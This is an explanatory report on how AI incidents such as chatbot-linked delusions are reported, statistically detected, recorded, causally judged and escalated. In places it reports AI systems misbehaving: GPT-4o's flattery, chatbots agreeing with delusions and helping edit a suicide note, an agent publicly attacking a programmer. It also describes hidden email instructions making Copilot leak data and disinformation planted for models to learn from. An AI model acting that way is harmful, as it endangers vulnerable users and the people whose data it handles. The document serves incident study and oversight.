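News-based databases depend on what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues found that only 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors sent in stories they happened to read. People who are poor or live far from English-language media are the least likely to appear in such databases. News coverage can also distort evidence before it reaches a database. The OECD lists the Danish study as an incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental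 Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), with the explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions. The researchers had expressly declined to make that causal claim.

### From single reports to a pattern

One person's bad experience may be a coincidence or part of a wider pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell which. Under aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular system, including relatives if the organisers allow it, report their experiences with it. An administrator continuously combines the reports to see how the system behaves, and decides in advance which results will lead to which actions. For ChatGPT, users might submit transcripts with notes, and a pattern of dangerous flattery would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model and examine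 why its own tests had missed the problem.

The administrator can be the provider, a deployer or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity. A provider knows when it changed the model and can change it again, but it can ignore what it finds. An outsider has little information beyond the reports and has to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

Examples from other fields in the United States suggest that collecting reports achieves little without the second and third parts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond to the customer. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling trends in them. By contrast, staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular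 vaccine, and have discovered several that way.

Social media sometimes combines individual reports by accident. In April 2025, so many people posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery on X that OpenAI withdrew the update in about a week. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives who had severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT. By June, these accounts had brought no comparable public response. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because the accounts reached the public as individual stories, while people could see the posts on X accumulating. They acknowledge that delusions are also harder to fix than a bad update.

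### A test that runs as reports arrive

A related paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), describes a statistical test for one kind of pattern, in which some groups of people suffer more than their share of harm. The administrator first lists the groups to watch, such as teenagers or women over 60. The groups may overlap. She also needs μ⁰, each group's share of the *reference population*, which is everyone who could have been harmed, such as all the chatbot's users. Finally, she chooses β, the degree of overrepresentation that concerns her, and α, the highest chance of a false alarm she will accept.

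The test asks whether the group's share of the reports, μ, is greater than βμ⁰. If teenagers are 10% of users and β is 2, it looks for convincing evidence that they send more than 20% of the reports. An ordinary significance test would mislead her, because she checks again after every report, and with enough checks a run of chance will eventually look like a finding. The sequential test therefore requires an extra margin. In its simplest form, it flags a group once the number of reports from that group, out of *t* reports in total, reaches

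*t*βμ⁰ + ½ √(2.07 *t* ln[*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² / α]),

where *k* is the number of groups. Including *k* guards against the flukes that come from watching many groups at once. With 20 groups and α at 0.1, the test would flag teenagers if they had sent 72 of the first 200 reports, or 36%. After 1,000 reports, 273 would be enough, or about 27%. The administrator can stop at the first flag or carry on. Either way, if the reports behave like independent draws from a stable stream, the chance that the test ever flags a group wrongly is at most 10%.

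Another version of the test works like a series of bets against the assumption that the group is not overrepresented. An imaginary stake grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it doesn't, and the test raises the alarm when the stake reaches *k*/α times its starting value (200 times in this example). This version usually needs fewer reports.

A flag shows that a group is overrepresented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the administrator has to make an assumption about how readily its members report. If the group's ratio of reports to harms is at most *b* times the average, its risk is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and no group's ratio is more than 25% above average, a flagged group has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

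Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they arrived in 2021, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before the vaccine was authorised for 12- to 15-year-olds. The simpler version above needed 69 reports for the men and 530 for the boys. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. The researchers knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis, though, because doctors' case reports had already identified it as a side effect.

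The mortgage test used complaints simulated from American loan records for 2019, because there was no archive of real ones. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and applicants were divided into 115 groups by sex, race and age. When applicants with sound finances were the most likely to complain, the betting version with β at 1.2 raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average, and the flagged group's true risk averaged 1.70 times the norm. With β at 1.8, it needed about 16,400 reports. When applicants with poor finances complained most, the first alarm at β = 1.2 came after 403 reports, and the flagged group's true risk was 1.65 times the norm. Unjustified complaints therefore made the test quicker and slightly less accurate, but it still found groups with a real grievance.

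These results are encouraging for chatbots, but an outside administrator would need to know who uses the product. Probably only the provider has a good estimate of how many of its users are teenagers.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug-safety agencies receive reports about thousands of medicines, often without knowing how many people took each one. One of their standard tools, the *proportional reporting ratio*, compares reports only with other reports. Applying it to chatbots requires four counts, shown here with invented numbers.

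| | Reports of reinforced delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 40 | *b* = 360 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 60 | *d* = 2,940 |

The ratio is

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (40/400) / (60/3,000) = 0.10/0.02 = 5.

Delusions make up five times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A as of the reports about its competitors. That is a good reason to investigate chatbot A, but it doesn't mean that its users are five times as likely to become deluded. If a billing error led to 1,600 more complaints about chatbot A, the number of reports about its other problems (*b*) would rise from 360 to 1,960 and the ratio would fall from 5 to 1, even though the same 40 people had reported delusions. If instead a newspaper story prompted 40 more users of chatbot A to report old cases of delusions, the ratio would rise to about 9.

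The ratio also can't detect a harm that all the products share. If every chatbot reinforced delusions equally and users reported this at the same rate, each would score about 1, however many people were affected. This is a serious weakness for detecting persistent problems such as excessive flattery, which may be common across the industry.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

A count of reports can't reveal the rate of harm unless we also know how many people were exposed, what share of harmed people report it, and how many reports are mistaken. Surveys from 2005 to 2017, cited by Mengesha and colleagues, found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud in the United States complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If harms from chatbots were reported at the same rate, 100 genuine reports would represent about 2,000 harms. If only 0.5% were reported, they would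 represent 20,000. The real reporting rate for chatbots is unknown, and it presumably varies with severity, from an annoying answer to a psychotic episode.

The Danish records have the same problem, even though the total number of patients is known. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, and Reiter describes the cases as less than 0.1% of patients. But the total includes patients who never used a chatbot, and the 38 include only those whose chatbot use a clinician noticed and recorded. The rate among patients who use chatbots could be much higher. Researchers would need to know how many patients use them to calculate it. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany, reports that such estimates are largely absent for clinical populations.

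Clinical trials avoid the problem because researchers observe every participant. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians watched, ready to stop the session if they saw a risk of harm. They stopped none, although in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor error. But with only 100 patients, finding no sessions that needed stopping is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean millions of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

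### More reports or more danger

Trends in reports can mislead too. If a chatbot's users triple in a year and a much-publicised lawsuit doubles the share of harmed users who report, reports rise sixfold while the danger to each user stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues designed their classification framework to separate these effects. The analyst starts with a narrowly defined question that fixes who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts and over what period. She then estimates total harm, *H*, and exposure, *E*, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, in two successive periods. The change in harm per exposure is

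ln[(*H*₂/*H*₁) / (*E*₂/*E*₁)].

A positive value means that harm has grown faster than use. The framework labels a trend "Escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "Mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "Concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but at greater risk, and "Receding" if exposure and harm per exposure both fall. A trend is "Unclassifiable" if the data are too weak. The analyst also states how far off each estimate could be, and a simulation draws thousands of possible values to show how often each label would apply.

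To limit the effect of publicity, analysts using the framework treat counts from news-based databases only as a minimum and look for better sources, such as compulsory filings or company data. Comparing two periods also cancels any bias that stays constant, but a burst of publicity in the second period can still distort the comparison if the analyst has only news reports.

The framework has produced a trend for two of five worked cases. American filings recorded 537 crashes of self-driving cars with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The simulation gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%. The case of chatbots and suicidal users, where the estimates show conversations growing faster than bad replies, also came out as "Mitigating", but with a weight of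 only 59%, against 32% for "Unclassifiable" and 10% for "Escalating". The researchers could not classify the other three cases, which were cyberattacks, deepfake scams and wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match. They could not classify the arrests because nobody systematically counts how often state and local police run facial-recognition searches.

The chatbot result warrants less confidence than the car result. The researchers applied OpenAI's October 2025 figure for suicidal planning to both full years, so their exposure estimate rises only with the number of users and would miss any increase in users' tendency to confide in chatbots. The evidence that responses improved also comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

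### What other industries do about unreliable reports

Reports from the public can be mistaken, exaggerated or malicious. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. They also expect that many people who are harmed will not report it.

Drug and vaccine safety systems treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof. VAERS, the US vaccine system, accepts reports from any patient, and the law also requires manufacturers and health professionals to report certain events, so it doesn't depend entirely on voluntary reports. When reports show an unusual pattern, investigators look more closely at the cases and study other data, such as medical records, that include people who reported nothing. A chatbot provider could similarly remove duplicate reports, check a sample against the transcripts and ask the people concerned what happened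 afterwards.

Under-reporting has been a bigger problem in aviation than false reports, because pilots who admit a mistake may fear for their licences. Reports to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System therefore go to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them promptly. For chatbots, confidentiality might help users who are embarrassed by what they wrote and clinicians who worry about their patients' privacy. It would do little for users who don't realise they have been harmed, so relatives also need to be able to report.

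Both systems also have permanent public funding. Independent projects that collect reports about algorithms often depend on grants, and Dai and colleagues warn that many disappear. Volunteers used Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, to report YouTube recommendations they regretted seeing. In 2021 the project produced statistical evidence that YouTube's algorithm was disproportionately responsible for such videos and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

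## Recording a harm and judging its cause

The record of a complaint about a chatbot has to contain enough for someone who was not involved to reconstruct what happened, because months can pass between the complaint and the decision. By then the provider may have replaced the model, the user may have deleted the conversations, and the employee who read the complaint may have changed jobs.

### What a record needs to contain

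A reviewer needs to know when the harm began, when the company detected it and when it ended. These dates can be ambiguous. If a filter flags a conversation in March but no employee reads it until June, the record should give both dates. A reviewer who saw only the June date would not know that the company could have acted during the previous three months.

The model's name is not enough to identify the system, because behaviour also depends on the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the provider writes and the model receives with every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. A reviewer who knew only the model version would have looked for the cause in the wrong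 place. The paper therefore recommends that developers log every change to the training and to the software around the model. Even a good log may not be enough to identify the cause. OpenAI had all its own records of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

The record also needs the full conversation, including anything the chatbot drew from its memory, uploaded files or the web. Staff should copy the memory immediately, because the chatbot may overwrite it the next time the user writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ezell and colleagues would keep this text too, because it can reveal a false assumption, though they warn that it does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

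The reviewer needs to know which safety filters were running, what they flagged, and whether the user saw a warning or a helpline number. If the filter missed a dangerous conversation, the company needs a better filter, but if the filter flagged it and nobody read the flag, the company needs more staff or fewer false alarms.

The record should describe the harm, the person who suffered it and any relevant vulnerability, such as youth or an earlier illness. It should say whether the company could have known about the vulnerability. For each decision, it should state who made it, when and why, and what they knew at the time. Without that last detail, a reviewer who knows how the case ended may judge an early decision too harshly. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals tampering and filing new findings as linked follow-up reports, so that the first account stays intact.

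### Three reporting templates

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria for incident reports from four existing schemes and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the name and version of the system, and the group affected are optional. This makes reporting easier for members of the public, who seldom know which version they were using, but a report could meet every requirement without identifying the model involved.

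Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, a brief for CSET, propose what companies should have to include in compulsory incident reports. They would require technical documents about the model, the wider system and the training data, along with an account of which safeguards existed before the incident and what the company did afterwards.

Sidhu and colleagues compared both schemes with the European Commission's official forms, then designed their own template. It requires the model's name and version, and the dates when the incident started, was discovered and ended. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. She describes what the system did without explaining why, and gives suspected causes in a separate field.

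| | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Six kinds of link, from direct cause to human error; the reporter may choose several | Technical factors, and separately other factors such as misuse or weak governance | Suspected contributing factors, with "unknown" as an option |
| Severity | A five-step scale from hazard to disaster, with optional figures | Seven factors, including duration and whether the people harmed can recover; no overall rating | Numbers of people affected and economic damage; no rating |
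| Who was affected | Groups such as consumers, children or workers | Individuals and organisations, whether they were users, and whether one group suffered disproportionately | A description, with separate counts of users and non-users |

A five-step scale is quick to use, but it hides differences within a step. A broken wrist and a year of mild depression might both count as an "incident". Dixon and Frase's seven factors would separate them, and duration, frequency and the size of the exposed population are particularly useful for standing conditions. However, to rank its cases by the seven factors, a company has to decide how much each one matters, and Dixon and Frase leave that to later work.

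The OECD's categories of cause do not fit chatbots well. Perset and colleagues put overreliance under the same heading as intentional misuse, so a lonely user's dependence on a companion chatbot falls into the same category as someone's use of facial recognition to spy on people. A reporter who chose only that heading would put the responsibility on the user, even if the product had encouraged the dependence. None of the templates has a separate field for a user's vulnerability, such as an earlier psychosis, although the reporter could mention it in a description.

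Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A short report is enough to identify cases that deserve investigation, but a governance review needs much more detail because reviewers have to work out whether the same harm could happen to other users.

### A completed record

Tom, an invented user, is 31 and had a psychotic episode at 24. In January 2026 he starts talking to a general-purpose chatbot most nights. He loses his job in February, and by spring he believes that former colleagues are following him. The chatbot responds that this is likely. On 20 May he goes into hospital, where he has no phone and restarts the antipsychotic medicine he had stopped taking. His sister complains to the provider on 9 June. The provider deletes conversations after 30 days unless a filter has flagged them.

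| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start of harm | Mid-March, as the sister remembers it | Estimated |
| First automatic flag | 28 March, for possible self-harm; nobody read it | Known |
| Detection by staff | 9 June, from the sister's complaint | Known |
| End of harm | Tom left hospital on 15 June; lasting effects unclear | Estimated |
| Model version | 3.1 until 14 April, then 3.2 | Known |
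| System prompt | Archived copy for each version | Known |
| Conversations | Complete from 10 to 20 May; before that, only two flagged conversations, from 28 March and 3 May | Known for those dates, otherwise unknown |
| Memory | On 20 May it included the note "colleagues are watching him" | Known for May, unknown for March |
| Safeguards | A filter for suicide and self-harm, none for delusions | Known |
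| Harm | Psychotic relapse and 26 days in hospital, confirmed by a hospital letter that Tom agreed to share | Known |
| Person affected | User, aged 31, with an earlier psychotic episode | Known |
| Whether Tom had told the chatbot of his illness | No mention in the surviving conversations | Unknown |
| Loss of job | February | Known |
| End of medication | Late April, judging by an uncollected prescription | Estimated |
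| Whether the chatbot encouraged him to stop the medicine | The conversations from that week no longer exist | Unknown |
| Other users affected | No search yet | Unknown |
| Decisions | On 10 June the duty reviewer, A. Shah, saved the remaining logs and opened a case because of the hospital stay | Known |

The template from Sidhu and colleagues defines the end date as the date on which the system returned to normal functioning. That date is hard to enter in Tom's case because his chatbot never stopped functioning normally in the engineers' sense, and it may still be agreeing with other users in the same way. The record therefore needs one end date for Tom's illness and another for the behaviour that may have contributed to it.

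Marking a field "unknown" also gives a reviewer more information than leaving it blank. Here, the evidence on whether the chatbot gave advice about medication is gone, but a reviewer could read a blank as meaning that it gave no such advice or that nobody checked.

### Direct cause, contributing factor or coincidence

Perset and colleagues call an AI system the *direct cause* of an incident if its malfunction or wrong output is the primary reason for the incident. The system is a *contributing factor* if it played a supporting or secondary role. If the harm would have happened in the same way without the system, the connection is a coincidence. The OECD's list has no option for coincidence, presumably because people submit reports only when they suspect a link.

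Any of these could describe Tom's case. If the chatbot told him in late April to stop his medicine and he did so that night, the chatbot was probably a direct cause of the relapse. If he first suspected his colleagues after losing his job, and the chatbot strengthened the suspicion by agreeing with him, it was a contributing factor. But he may have been relapsing already. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, and Tom may have spent his nights with the chatbot because he was ill. The logs would then be a record of a worsening illness that the chatbot did nothing to cause.

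Lawyers commonly start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct (the *but-for test*). The AI Incident Database uses the same logic to decide whether a system is "implicated". The test works well for a single piece of advice. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user takes it within the hour, it's fairly easy to imagine what would have happened without that reply.

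The test breaks down when harm builds up over months. Suppose Tom received 4,000 replies. If any one of them were removed, he would almost certainly still have fallen ill, so no single reply passes the test, even if together they made him ill. Treating all the replies as one cause avoids that problem, but the reviewer then has to decide what Tom would have done instead. He might have slept, talked to his sister, or found an internet forum full of people who also believed they were being followed. And if stopping the medicine and months of agreement from the chatbot would each have been enough to bring on the relapse, neither passes the test, because the other would have caused it anyway.

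Even good statistics would not settle an individual case. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 people with Tom's history relapse within six months, and that among otherwise similar people who use a chatbot heavily the figure is 300. If *r*₀ is the ordinary risk and *r*₁ the risk among heavy users, the share of the heavy users' relapses that would not have happened without the chatbot is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁ = (300 − 200) / 300 = 1/3.

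The chatbot caused 100 relapses, but a court that asks whether it more probably than not made the difference would answer no for each of the 300 people, because the chance is one in three. That chance exceeds one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot neither prevented any relapses nor hastened any that would have happened within the six months anyway. If it hastened some, it affected more than 100 people.

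Nobody has such figures for chatbots yet, but the example shows that a narrow definition of harm can miss cases. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm, which could exclude many cases in which a chatbot made an existing illness worse.

### Judging the case as a suspected drug reaction

Doctors have long had to judge whether a medicine harmed a patient who was already ill. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partner centre in Uppsala, Sweden, sort suspected drug reactions into six categories. The assessor mainly considers the timing, the other possible explanations, and whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug. The same categories can be used for chatbots if the assessor instead considers whether the user recovered after stopping the conversations.

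| WHO category | What the assessor has to find | When Tom's case would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery on stopping, and a specific, recognisable reaction; if necessary, the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again | Practically never, because no known psychiatric symptom is specific to chatbots |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, recovery on stopping | If he had kept his job, taken his medicine throughout and recovered after he stopped chatting |
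| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event | On the facts in the record |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations | If old messages showed that he held the same beliefs in December, before he used the chatbot |
| Conditional | Too little evidence for now, with more to come | On 10 June, before the hospital letter arrived |
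| Unassessable | Insufficient or contradictory evidence that nobody can add to or check | If every conversation had gone and nobody could say when he fell ill |

Tom's case is "possible". The beliefs appeared about two months after he began to use the chatbot, so the timing is consistent with the chatbot being a cause, but his earlier illness, his lost job and the missed medicine are also plausible explanations. His recovery is weak evidence about the cause, because he gave up the chatbot and restarted the medicine on the same day. The evidence would be stronger if he became deluded again after going back to the chatbot while still taking the medicine, but no doctor could ethically ask him to try this.

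"Possible" is a weak verdict that would also fit many coincidences. The method also suits drugs better than chatbots, because every tablet of a medicine contains the same substance, whereas Tom's provider changed the model halfway through. The chatbot also responded to what he wrote, so his suspicions shaped its replies, which in turn strengthened his suspicions. Still, to use the categories, an assessor must state which evidence is missing. Tom's case could move up to "probable" if the conversations from late April showed that the chatbot had persuaded him to stop his medicine, because the missed medicine would then be part of the chatbot's effect rather than a rival explanation.

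### Why the system behaved as it did

Deciding that a chatbot contributed to a harm doesn't explain why it wrote what it wrote. The AI Incident Database hosts a classification called Goals, Methods and Failures, which covers what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, each entry has a confidence label, either "known" or "potential". For Tom's case, an editor might enter a language model as the known technology and a tendency to agree with users as a potential failure. The label applies only to the technical classification, so a "known" failure would not mean that the failure made Tom ill. Editors have not applied the classification to the whole database, so an incident without a label may be one that nobody has analysed.

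Public reports usually give only enough detail to label a harm's cause broadly. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minorities. The database attributes the insults to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the chatbot's data were skewed. An investigator with internal records might learn whether the skew came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

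Ezell and colleagues designed their own framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, but much of it applies to chatbots too. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the pilot's mistake to the management decisions that made it likely. They look for causes in three places:

- *System factors* are features of the product that stay the same for every user, such as its training, its system prompt and the *scaffolding*, the code that assembles the model's input and handles its output. Tom's provider may have trained the model on users' ratings, which tend to reward agreement. The scaffolding may also have presented the memory note about his colleagues as an established fact.
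- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, and include the task, the tools and the information available. Tom gave a one-sided account and may never have mentioned his diagnosis.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The chatbot might have overlooked a remark about the medicine, treated a symptom as a workplace dispute, or recognised the symptom and agreed with him anyway. The term does not imply that the system thinks as a person does.

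These factors suggest different repairs. The provider could change how it trains the model, store memories as the user's claims instead of as facts, or have the chatbot ask about sleep and medication when a user describes being followed. To choose between them, investigators can rerun the saved conversation on the same model version, with the same memory and settings. They need to do this many times because a chatbot's replies vary. If the model confirmed Tom's suspicions in 70 of 100 runs with the memory note and in 20 of 100 without it, the note would explain much of why the model confirmed them. The experiment can't show whether Tom would have stayed well if he had received better replies.

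Investigators cannot run such tests if the provider has discarded the old model or the system prompt. Without the logs, they may be unable to explain a fault even after the company has fixed it. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or had recognized that they were not and followed them anyway.

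Some evidence lies outside the company's systems. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency, like the one that investigates American air crashes, partly to find out how much users trusted and relied on a system. In Tom's case, that would mean interviewing him and his sister.

### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

The conversations that best explain a psychological harm are often the ones the user would least want a stranger to read. Deleting them early protects the user's privacy but can make it impossible to judge what caused the harm.

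In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days of records would cover a fault that a user reports the next morning, but not a decline over several months. Tom's sister complained only 20 days after he went into hospital, and almost four months of conversations had already been deleted. The two-year period might not have applied, because a user can come to harm without violating the usage policies.

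Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that the company extends when a case needs investigation, with a longer period from the start for riskier uses, such as help with financial decisions. A chatbot company would then keep conversations about suicide or delusions longer than conversations about recipes. This would give reviewers the evidence they need, but it would also expose the company's most sensitive conversations to any hacker who broke in. Removing names gives limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and five months of talk about one's job, family and illness can identify a person without a name.

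Users may also ask a company to delete their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right, with exceptions that include data the company needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. After he recovers, Tom might well want everything he wrote deleted. If the provider agrees, it could keep the dates, the model version, the filter's flags and its own decisions, but no one could later check its judgement of the cause against the conversation. Where the law allows, a company could instead copy the relevant conversations to a restricted store as soon as it opens a case, tell the user, and set a date for deleting them.

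A user who has died cannot consent or object. The GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, although EU countries may make their own rules. The question became a public dispute in October 2026 over the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, as Michigan Public reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). But Rottenberg had hidden much of her distress from her family, friends and therapist. She left hundreds of pages of conversations with ChatGPT, in which she discussed increasingly serious suicidal thoughts and the chatbot helped edit her suicide note, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*.

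Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had refused to release dead users' private conversations to researchers without the users' consent. In a *Vanity Fair* essay on 9 October, Reiley urged the company to give researchers access. She called the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that relies on personal information, and wrote that researchers had been asking for such data "loud and clear". An OpenAI spokesperson expressed sympathy and described the company's work with clinicians on its safeguards. The statement, as Giacomazzo reports it, did not address access to the conversations.

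Reiley also gave ChatGPT the manuscript of her book about her daughter and asked it to judge its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong, but that this did not prove it had caused the death. That distinction is sound, but the reply is not evidence about the cause, because ChatGPT was responding to a bereaved mother's account more than a year later, quite possibly running on a different model.

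Altman's objection has some merit. Rottenberg chose not to tell her parents or her therapist what she told ChatGPT, and other users may have secrets they would want kept from their families after death. The conversations may also describe living people who never consented. But a rule that always requires the user's own consent would exclude almost every fatal case, because few people will have given it in advance. Researchers would then study mainly people who survived, and might miss whatever distinguished the conversations of those who died.

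OpenAI could let researchers study a dead user's conversations without publishing them or even sharing them with the family. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents examine sensitive systems on the company's premises or through a secure connection, and a similar arrangement could cover conversations. OpenAI could also ask users whether researchers may study their conversations after their death, much as countries ask people about organ donation. However, the users who agreed might differ from those who refused, and users who have already died cannot be asked.

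## Choosing the thresholds that start a review

The duty reviewer opened Tom's case because he had gone into hospital. If he had only slept badly and quarrelled with his sister, the complaint might have stayed in a file, and the reviewer would have had no rule for deciding whether that was right. A company can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding in advance what will start a governance review. It can choose from five kinds of threshold.

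A single event can be enough to start a review if it is grave, such as a death, a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital. Waiting for a second death is hard to defend. But some deaths will follow a conversation with the system by coincidence, so a sensible rule requires a plausible link between the system and the outcome as well as a grave outcome.

Several less serious cases can together justify a review if they share a cause. Suppose six users complain in one month that a chatbot urged them to stop seeing their families. None of them is ill, but if all six complaints came after the same update, the company has good reason to examine that update.

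When a harm is a standing condition, new cases arrive every week, so no case or small group stands out. The company then needs a *tolerance*, the highest rate of harm it will accept without a review.

Some events are so dangerous that a review should start before they hurt anyone. An update might accidentally switch off the self-harm filter on every child's account. Even if an engineer notices within the hour and no child has seen a harmful reply, the company needs to know how the update passed its checks.

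A near miss is an event that almost harms a particular person, as when the brother talked his sister out of stopping her heart medicine. A near miss can reveal as much about a fault as an injury would, but only if someone reports it.

### Eight criteria tried on ten incidents

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that uses four of these thresholds. The researchers found in testing that it also needed a tolerance. They had reviewed AI laws and the incident rules of other fields, including health, finance and aviation, and reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight. An assessor applies the criteria in order and either escalates the incident to other countries, alerts them to it, or discards it.

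1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident she is, and keeps doubtful cases while investigators look further.
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as defence?
3. Has an AI system given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system)? Has a developer lost control of its system? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, with or without harm.
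4. Does the incident share a root cause with an earlier incident or near miss? If so, the assessor judges their combined harm. The earlier event must have occurred within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale in any one category?
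6. Has the harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that one country can't contain?
7. Is some of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other countries?
8. Did the world narrowly avoid a harm of level 4 or 5, through a failure that could recur in other developers' systems or in other countries? This leads to an alert.

The researchers then tried the procedure on ten documented incidents and on variations of each.

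| Incident | Main risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Cyberattack | Escalate |
| Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent | Psychological harm, harm to children | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Interacting AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbots from several companies were linked to psychosis, suicide and dependence | Psychological harm | Escalate |
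| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Loss of control | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Biological or chemical weapons | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets | Military use | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert the police before a school shooting in Canada | Public safety | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for an AI-assisted influence campaign | Manipulation | Escalate |
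| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Manipulation | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on events with a clear start and a traceable role for the AI, such as the hacking. The Moltbook case shows why the near-miss criterion is useful. Researchers could read about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in the database, but they reported the fault and it was fixed within hours. Little harm followed, so the severity criterion alone would have missed the case.

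The ricin case did not qualify because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the school-shooting case did not qualify because the chatbot was a possible means of detection, not a cause. The reason for excluding the military case is less satisfactory. That case was probably the most serious of the ten, and it was rejected under a defence exclusion even though the written criteria say that no field is excluded.

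Ten incidents are too few to represent every kind of risk. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that many of the answers were judgement calls, and they recommend repeating the exercise with policymakers and developers. The procedure identifies incidents that need several governments to cooperate, which is a much stricter test than whether one provider should re-examine one chatbot. A "discard" in the table therefore does not mean that the company concerned had nothing to review. A company could leave out the two criteria about other countries and review any serious near miss that might recur in its own product.

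### Why psychological harm never scored as severe

Neither the chatbot case nor the Grok case reached level 4 in any single category. The categories include physical injury, financial loss, privacy and civil rights, but not mental health. The descriptions of level 4 refer mainly to tangible damage, which gives assessors no benchmark for months of distress, emotional dependence or humiliation. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores.

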